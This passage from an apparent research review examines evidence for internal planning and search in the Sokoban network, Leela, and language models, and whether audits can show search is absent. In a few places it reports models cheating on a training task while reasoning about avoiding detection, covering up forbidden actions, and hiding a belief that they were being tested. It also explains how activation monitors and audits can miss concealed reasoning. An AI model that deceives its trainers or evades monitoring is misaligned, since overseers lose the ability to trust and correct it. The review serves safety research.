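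Leela represents a future move, works out some of its consequences and uses the result to choose its current move. Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares that line with others. They also chose puzzles where calculation was likely to matter, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

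### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether Leela compares alternative continuations. It used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good continuations, where Leela gave each first move a probability of around one half. Replacing the activations at the destination of one first move made Leela more likely to play the other, as expected when two moves compete for the same probability. But disturbing the *third* move of one continuation often had the same effect, so Leela's choice between the two first moves depends partly on what each would make possible later.

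The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one best line. They are still the best evidence that Leela compares alternatives, though they don't reveal a comparison mechanism like the one in the Sokoban network. Cruz also tested for longer lookahead, using the earlier set of about 22,000 puzzles and another 2,200 that were seven moves long. The fifth move clearly affected the first in many types of puzzle. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

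The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight example. In those puzzles, patching the head lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73. The head mattered less in other types of puzzle, and in some types no single head had a strong effect. Cruz could not say whether this is true planning or "sophisticated pattern matching". A network might recognize a familiar three-move combination as a single pattern, and so represent the third move without having calculated it.

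Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted its activations to counteract the late layers' bias towards safe play, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

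The condition's proposed wording depends on how often the comparison determines what a model does, and an inspector can't establish that just by finding the search machinery. Mistakes don't show that the machinery is missing, either. Sandmann and colleagues found that nearly half the puzzles Leela got wrong in this way led to checkmate, so a tester who saw only the moves could easily have concluded that Leela wasn't looking ahead.

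The table sets out what the studies have found in each network.

| Part of search | Sokoban network | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | Yes, partial paths that grow at the same time | Probably, in puzzles with two good lines |
| Predicted consequences | Yes, where pushes lead and what blocks them | Yes, along the best line |
| Evaluation | Yes, but mainly whether a path connects or fails | Not separated from prediction |
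| Comparison | Yes, stronger paths suppress weaker ones | Indirect evidence only |
| Backtracking | Yes | Not shown |
| Separate objective | None found | Not investigated |

### What it took to find it

The Sokoban network shows that training for reward alone can produce planning that nobody designed. Leela isn't evidence of this, because it was trained partly to imitate the results of a tree search. In the Sokoban network, the competition between paths had formed after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The network's design probably helped, since its layers are recurrent and its memory has the same layout as the board. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model doesn't search just because it wasn't trained to.

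Guez and colleagues described the network's behaviour in 2019, but the account of its algorithm didn't appear until 2025, after several teams had worked on it. The network has only 1.29 million parameters and plays one game on a grid with 64 usable squares. For Leela, researchers have so far described only some parts of the algorithm.

The researchers also had advantages they would not have with most models. They knew the rules of both games and could generate as many positions as they liked. They could check a suspected plan against the moves that followed or against a known best line. Most importantly, each network, unlike a model that works with text, keeps separate activations for each square of a board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan and what it might look like.

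## Finding planning in language models

Researchers looking for planning in language models have mostly studied text in which earlier words depend on a later one, because these models have no game board on which to look for a plan. In rhyming verse, for example, the last word of a line has to rhyme, and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model that writes a good couplet without written reasoning may be planning in its activations, which is called latent planning.

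In 2025, Anthropic researchers set out to show that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan its rhymes, but found that it does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, its activations contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, since "like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model ended the line with "green". They then added the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. However, they found patterns for planned words in only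 about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Later studies have therefore used models with public weights.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or idea that does two things:

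- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later on, and not just as the next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it, as "like a" prepares for "rabbit".

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why both forward and backward planning are necessary. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whether or not it had represented "Austin", so there is no backward planning.

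Many earlier studies used a weaker standard. They trained a probe to predict a future word from a model's activations and treated success as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict many future tokens when a model is just counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting this way requires no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

They looked for planning with transcoders. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes each token's activations separately. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the MLP. If h is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

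z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where f is a simple fixed function and training sets the W's and b's. Training also keeps almost all the numbers in z at zero for any given input. Each number in z is called a feature, and ideally it responds to only one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then trace which features activate which others. The Haiku study used a more elaborate version of the same tool.

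### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over the more common "a" only if it has some information about the noun to come.

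All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80 per cent on "an". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, even when "an" was correct. A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors, because in a similar task with "is" and "are", they could work out how many dogs were left and still write "there are 1 dog".

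In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article, and it activated other features that make "an" more likely. To test whether such features affect the choice of article, the researchers set them to zero where a model had been right, which made "an" less likely. Where a model had been wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they probably have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help. Zeroing or boosting the original features had little effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

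Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. They froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, which means that much of the planning features' influence passes through intermediate features.

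This meets both conditions for planning, but the plan extends only one word past the article. There is also no sign of alternative nouns. The model represents one noun and produces the article that grammar requires for it.

### Planning a whole line

To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen-3 model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines. The five models then wrote second lines for these. The largest of the five produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if only the vowel had to match.

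It seems to do this without much planning. The rhyme has little influence on how it begins the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then direct its attention back to the end of the first line, and it copies the rhyming sound from there. This is how it continued "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and asked the model for the new rhyme, it did no better with the new line than with the original.

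Researchers found some planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly before the word appeared, for example before "in the night". Adding such features while a model was writing a story could produce whole phrases like "had a recurring dream", and larger models produced such phrases more often. So planning increases with scale in these models, but it seldom reaches far ahead.

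One possible reason is that ordinary training does little to reward planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" from the training text, so its mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If so, results from ordinary text prediction may understate how much models plan after heavy reinforcement learning.

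Maar and colleagues came to a much stronger conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. Their method doesn't use transcoders. To change an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they averaged the activations at one token over many first lines with each ending. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at that token in a new poem. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

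The same method worked on questions with answers like "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, changing the intended noun also changed the article before it. This agrees with the Qwen-3 results on "a" and "an", but shows the effect in smaller models.

The two studies disagree about backward planning in verse. Maar and colleagues took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the second line's last word, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the line's remaining words must lead towards the rhyme.

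Model size can't fully explain this disagreement, because both studies included Qwen-3. The difference between the tests probably explains more of it. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, so it could find a rhyming word however the second line was worded. Without the first line, any help in predicting the rhyming word has to come from the second line, which makes the test more sensitive. But this test doesn't show when the preparation began. The words "in the" make "night" easier to guess, and a model could write them without having planned the rest of the line.

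The two results are consistent if most of these models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words of the line. Maar and colleagues' closer study of one model, Gemma-2 9B, supports this explanation. Two attention heads in that model carry much of the information about the rhyme, and they usually affect word choice only towards the end of the line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Another weakness of changing the activations at the last word of the first line, as a test of planning, is that it may only change the model's record of that line. If the activations now represent "fear" instead of "fright", the model can use them at the end of the second line to find a rhyme for "fear" without having planned one. The line break is a better place to test because the word to be rhymed isn't there.

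Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, starting with probes. In ordinary text, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, although the rhyme was also about eight tokens away. The line break's advantage over the next token grew with model size.

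They then used activation patching, the method from the Leela study. They took pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
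| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model that clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other 13, patching there changed the rhyme in at most 7 per cent of cases, even though probes could detect the rhyme there in several of them. Hanna and Ameisen warned about this situation, in which the information is present but the model relies on another source.

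In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads transfer most of it. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but when the researchers isolated the path through these heads, patching all five changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases.

The percentages are rough, since they come from only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be sampling noise. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Size matters within the Gemma-3 family, where only the largest model has this mechanism. But Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and doesn't have it, so some feature of architecture or training that nobody has identified must matter too.

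Ma and Rui's patching shows that the model has stored a sound it has to match at the line break, but not that it has already chosen a word. This is less than what Anthropic found in Haiku. A writer who knows that a line must rhyme with "fright" may not yet have planned which word will end it.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish planning from improvisation at each step, using features similar to those of a transcoder. To count as evidence of planning, a feature must favour a word that comes later in the output. Suppressing the feature early must also remove that word and change both the next token and at least one token in between. If suppressing it matters only just before the word appears, the model is improvising.

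They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected only the last word, so Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned one for the same prompt.

Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in even smaller models, but they averaged over many lines, which can reveal a tendency too weak to show up in a single poem. The stricter criteria may also explain some of the difference.

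Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned when it wrote programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for that "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

In another task, the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. It normally used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6. Before it wrote the opening bracket, a feature already favoured the "2" that comes near the end. Without this feature, it began writing a different, incorrect program that calculated each number from the previous one.

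Here a later token clearly influences the choice of method. But the second method appeared only after the researchers suppressed the first, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had evaluated both.

The model also switched between planning and improvising within a single task, sometimes from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues left out cases they couldn't classify, such as those where the future word was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for different tasks. Planning in these models looks like a collection of separately learned skills, so failing to find it in one task is weak evidence that it's absent from another.

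### Plans that change

A plan can also change while a model writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, make 60 successive guesses at the heights of randomly chosen people. They measured how well the activations at one point predicted a later guess. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, they improved as the sequence went on, until they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

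Yan and colleagues think prompts written by people are slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its early plans depend too much on general expectations. The plans shift and then settle as the model writes more. They also had the models continue a list of 64 random numbers. When the true average was 10, the Llama model's first number averaged −1.9. After 64 of the model's own numbers instead, the next one averaged 9.4. The bias was much smaller in the Qwen model.

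This study relies on decoding alone, so the objection about counting applies to it. The models always chose the most likely token when guessing heights, and a sequence that settled into a pattern would become easier to predict whether or not the model was planning. The results also don't show a model abandoning an early plan because it found a flaw in it, as the Sokoban network does when it backtracks.

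### From planning to search

A model can represent a word in advance and write towards it without searching. It would fail the condition as worded earlier only if it also chose by comparing where several possibilities lead.

Haiku comes closest to internal search of the language models in these studies. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing one led Haiku to use the other. The two words may compete much as paths do in the Sokoban network. But nobody has shown that Haiku works out a line for each word and compares the lines. It could have used "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

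The best evidence that models keep track of whole alternatives comes from small models trained to find paths. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) used problems with two correct routes and one decoy, which had no intermediate points in common. It measured how much information the activations contained about each route before the model began its answer. On short routes, the activations of an ordinarily trained model contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45.

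The models therefore seem to retain something about a second solution. But these are correlations, and the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the second route affected the answer. A model might mark every point that connects to the goal and then follow whichever route it reaches first. The results don't show that it scores the two correct routes.

A task can also appear to require search when it doesn't. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre. The model is given the end point of one branch and has to name that branch's first point in a single forward pass. It is easier to work back from the end point, since only one path leads to the centre, than to follow every branch outwards until one reaches the right end. In a small transformer that had learned to solve graphs with three or more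 branches, attention was concentrated on the correct branch and moved backwards along it. This suggests that the model traced one path without comparing the branches.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many steps larger models could plan. GPT-4o reached five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and no written reasoning. These are the longest problems on which the models did detectably better than guessing, so they may still have made many mistakes. Models trained on five-step problems managed up to eight steps, but none learned anything from training only on problems with six or more. Models that could write out the steps solved 20-step problems.

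GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing anything down, so this limit has probably risen. But a higher score wouldn't show whether a model compares alternatives or follows a single chain of steps.

A limited search found no 2026 study that shows a frontier model comparing several candidate plans. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a way to translate activations into text. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description is assumed to be better if it leads to a more accurate reconstruction. For a couplet like the one about the carrot, the descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 considering possible rhymes in advance and intending to end with "rabbit". Anthropic doesn't describe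 any scoring or comparison of the rhymes, and warns that the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

In a more worrying example from the same work, the descriptions indicated that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. If the descriptions are accurate, the model was reasoning silently about how to achieve something its trainers didn't want. It may have compared several ways of hiding what it had done, or thought of only one.

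## Showing by inspection that search is absent

Researchers can show that a network searches by finding one search mechanism and demonstrating that it affects the network's behavior. To show that a network doesn't search, they have to rule out such mechanisms in every part of the network and on every input it might receive. The studies of Sokoban, Leela and language models looked for evidence that search is present, but a developer who applies the condition needs evidence that it is absent before accepting any model.

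Inspectors can't rule out search by checking inputs or groups of neurons one at a time. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are just ten tokens long, and a group of only 50 neurons contains about 10¹⁵ smaller groups that might form a mechanism. The wording proposed earlier makes the task slightly easier, because a search counts only if it determines what the model does in enough cases to matter. But a model that searches on a small fraction of inputs can still be dangerous, and inspectors don't know in advance which inputs those are.

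*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that looking inside models can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Similarly, inspection can show that a model performs search, but failing to find search is only weak evidence that it is absent, and how weak depends on how the inspectors looked.

### A null result in chess

Wichers (2024), in *Visualizing neural network planning*, tried to detect internal search using a guess that if a network represents other states after encoding its input, it stores them in the same format as the encoded input. If so, a decoder trained to reconstruct the current state from the encoded input should also be able to turn later activations into pictures of those other states.

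The first test used the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. A recurrent network learned to predict how many cells would be alive after two, three or four time steps. The decoder learned only to reproduce the starting grid and to make its pictures look realistic. When Wichers applied it to the network's later activations, the average correlation between the grids it produced and the true later grids was 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the set-up. The method could therefore read the network's intermediate states, although this task required no planning.

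Wichers then tried the method on an AlphaZero model for chess. The decoder often produced the current position with seemingly random pieces added or removed. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. Either the network did no search, or the decoder failed to find it.

Wichers took the second possibility seriously. People who plan their day think of "drive to work" without picturing the road in detail. A chess network might similarly evaluate "attack the kingside" without representing where every piece would stand, in which case its activations would contain no future board position to decode.

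In the same year, Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela, a chess network of the same family, using a method that didn't require the network to store whole boards. This shows that Wichers's null result was not enough to conclude that chess networks don't look ahead. It doesn't prove that Wichers missed anything, because the two networks differ.

### Other ways to miss a search

Inspectors can look for the wrong algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, which breaks numbers down into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A probe for carries could have failed even though the network added perfectly. The Sokoban network is a closer precedent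 because researchers who looked for a stored value for each plan missed its search at first.

A model may also search only on some inputs. Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead varies strongly with the type of position, so a test on the wrong positions could miss it. The problem is worse for language models, which accept a far wider range of inputs. If a model searches on one prompt in a million, inspectors who try 100,000 random prompts have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it search. A model that searches only when its input contains a particular signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048, is even harder to catch with random prompts.

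Finally, a network may spread a search over many components. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. If a search were as redundant, deleting any one part would have almost no effect, and inspectors could test every part in turn without finding the search. Testing one head at a time would have missed the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B.

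### Accounting for every part

One approach is to explain the entire network. If researchers had a complete list of what a network represents, they could check that nothing on the list takes part in a search. Anthropic researchers have called this idea enumerative safety.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Proving that search is absent requires completing all three steps for every part, not just the few that would be enough to prove it is present.

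For several years, the main tool for the first step was the sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder. It rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic extracted dictionaries of up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, so the features did not cover everything the model could recall.

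For the condition, the important part of the activations is the remainder, which the dictionary fails to reproduce. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's version, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. OpenAI reported a loss equivalent to about a tenfold reduction in training compute for a dictionary of 16 million features from GPT-4, the largest system of that period to which anyone had publicly applied the method. These results are now two years old, but they show why a long list of harmless features is not enough to rule out a search, which could be in whatever the list leaves out.

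Newer work studies the network's own neurons, which avoids this kind of loss because it doesn't rely on an imitation of the network. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons seemed too muddled to study mostly because of poor tools and fixable faults in early networks. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

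Other recent studies have similar findings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

If these findings hold up, they bring enumeration much closer than it was in 2024, but two gaps remain. The first is that even a small remainder is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, each with two poles, so a remainder of 2 to 4 per cent would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, and offers the whole account as a working hypothesis.

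The second gap would remain even if the remainder were zero, because correctly describing every neuron does not explain the algorithm. In the Sokoban network, the search comes from the connections between path channels, so an inspector could label every channel correctly and still miss the search. A complete list would therefore have to include how the parts interact, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts.

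### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input without testing each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can run a network this small on all of them and so prove its accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible for longer lists.

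A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works. These networks pay the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can therefore check how strongly numbers compete for attention in small groups, instead of checking every full list, and put an upper limit on how much the rest of the network could disturb the result. The researchers tried 102 such strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was many small errors with no apparent structure. Each was harmless, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction.

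These proofs concern accuracy, and a network could be accurate with or without search. But the same method suggests an alternative to proving that search is absent. Researchers would identify a mechanism that involves no search, then prove that it determines the output on every input and that nothing else in the network has enough influence to change it. Any search elsewhere in the weights would then not affect the model's output, which is all the proposed wording requires.

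The networks that take four numbers as input are far smaller than useful models. They have one attention layer and fewer than ten thousand parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters is at least a hundred million times larger. The larger model's task also has no definition as simple as "output the largest number", and for language it is unclear what theorem one would need to prove.

### Arguments weaker than proof

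The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, has tried to find a method that is less demanding than proof but still reasons from a network's structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea of a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Such an argument makes an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and revises it when someone points out a connection.

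Suppose two parts of a network are each active on one input in 1,000, and the network does something dangerous only if both are active. With no further information, the estimated chance that both are active is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If someone then notices that both parts respond to the same rare word, the estimate may rise to as much as one in 1,000. Proving the lower figure would require ruling out every such connection, while a heuristic argument provides an immediate estimate that may need to be revised later.

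Inspection would help with rare inputs, which testing on random samples tends to miss. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers of one, two and four layers would produce a token so unlikely that ordinary sampling would probably never show it. One group of methods extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs to extreme values. These methods worked better than plain sampling, but deliberately looking for inputs that produced the token worked better still.

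That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace testing with an argument about structure, at least with the methods of 2024. The task was also easier than showing that search is absent, because a token is easy to recognize in the output. To apply the approach to search, researchers would need to explain the model's normal behaviour and estimate how often some other mechanism takes over. Nobody has given such an explanation for a frontier model, and frontier models are far larger than a four-layer transformer.

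### Limits from theory

Some writers on alignment cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody can check a model for deception directly. The theorem concerns properties of which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This doesn't settle whether inspectors can check for search. One reason is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, which may run forever. A fixed network has a finite number of weights, accepts inputs of limited length and finishes each forward pass after a fixed number of steps. Someone with unlimited time could run it on every input and record every activation. This would be absurdly impractical, but the theorem is about what is impossible in principle.

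The other reason is that "runs a search" describes how a program computes its answers, not which answers it gives. Two tic-tac-toe programs can choose the same move in every position, one by looking it up in a table and the other by playing out the rest of the game. They compute the same function, but only the second one searches, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the difference between them. Checking for search may still be hard, because some questions about how arbitrary programs run are also undecidable, and even a finite problem can be too large for any computer.

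Results on computational complexity are more relevant because they concern how the work grows with the size of a network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of circuit discovery, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce a network's output without the rest. They proved that many of these problems are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest types of network. If the standard conjectures of computer science hold, no method can solve every instance of an intractable problem in a reasonable time. Many of the problems stay hard even when some features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer would do.

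But these worst-case results show that some networks defeat any efficient method, not that ordinarily trained networks do. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that have efficient solutions. An inspector doesn't need the smallest circuit and may be able to use a larger one that is easier to find. However, cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that someone who controls training can give a model some behaviours that no efficient test will detect.

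*The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that advanced AI, like many ecosystems, may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. If so, studying its internals in fine detail will not reliably predict what it does. A commenter replied that coarse facts may still be easy to extract. For example, anyone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its exact moves without running it.

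Whether a network searches is a coarse fact in this sense, so irreducibility alone doesn't prevent us from finding out. But this reply works best for showing that search is present. Someone who has found a tree search and a preference for winning positions can draw useful conclusions without understanding the rest of the network. Showing that search is absent is harder because it requires ruling out search everywhere in the network.

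### The tools in late 2026

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had replaced ambitious reverse engineering with work on specific practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

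Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it does. The team has also had to investigate real incidents, including models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In these investigations, the team tries to learn what a model was "thinking" on one occasion, which is a much narrower question than whether it ever searches.

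Tools that translate activations into text suit this narrower purpose. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for deployed models, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that descriptions from one such tool helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. AI agents also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with the tool than without it.

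*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the tool can bring out information that a model has but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text.

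The descriptions can therefore reveal a lot, but their training gives no assurance that they leave nothing out. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, training compares an activation h with AR(z), its reconstruction from the description z, and lowers the average of

1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where the cosine is 1 if the reconstruction points in exactly the same direction as the original. Take an invented activation with two numbers, (10, 1), in which the first stands for the topic of the text and the second for a comparison between two plans. A description that mentions only the topic might lead to the reconstruction (10, 0). The cosine is 10 ÷ √101, or about 0.995, so leaving out the comparison costs only 0.005. Even an accurate reconstruction can miss the one thing an inspector wants to know.

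The start of training may add to this problem. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the describing and reconstructing models are both first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text up to that point. The describing model therefore begins by summarizing what the monitored model has read. Later training can add other content, but nothing specifically rewards describing how the monitored model chooses what to write.

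Some other tools let inspectors ask about search directly. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, and a similar tool, the activation oracle, is a lightly retrained copy of the monitored model. Inspectors could ask either tool whether the monitored model is comparing several plans. An answer of "no" would be weak evidence unless the tool had already answered correctly about models known to compare plans.

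Another tool, the J++ lens, reads out concepts represented in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. These tools mostly show what a model represents at a particular place and moment, whereas search is a process. A description that mentions two rhymes suggests that the model may be searching, but causal experiments are needed to show that it is. The model may also be searching when the description mentions no rhymes.

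### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that can't prove search is absent may still lower the probability that it is present, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of models like the one under inspection contain a search that matters. The audit in this example detects it in 80 per cent of those models (the catch rate) and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of the others (the false-alarm rate).

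Out of 1,000 such models, 300 search and 700 don't. The audit catches 240 of the 300 and misses 60. It passes 665 of the other 700 and raises a false alarm on 35. A total of 725 models therefore pass, of which 60 search:

60 ÷ 725 ≈ 8%

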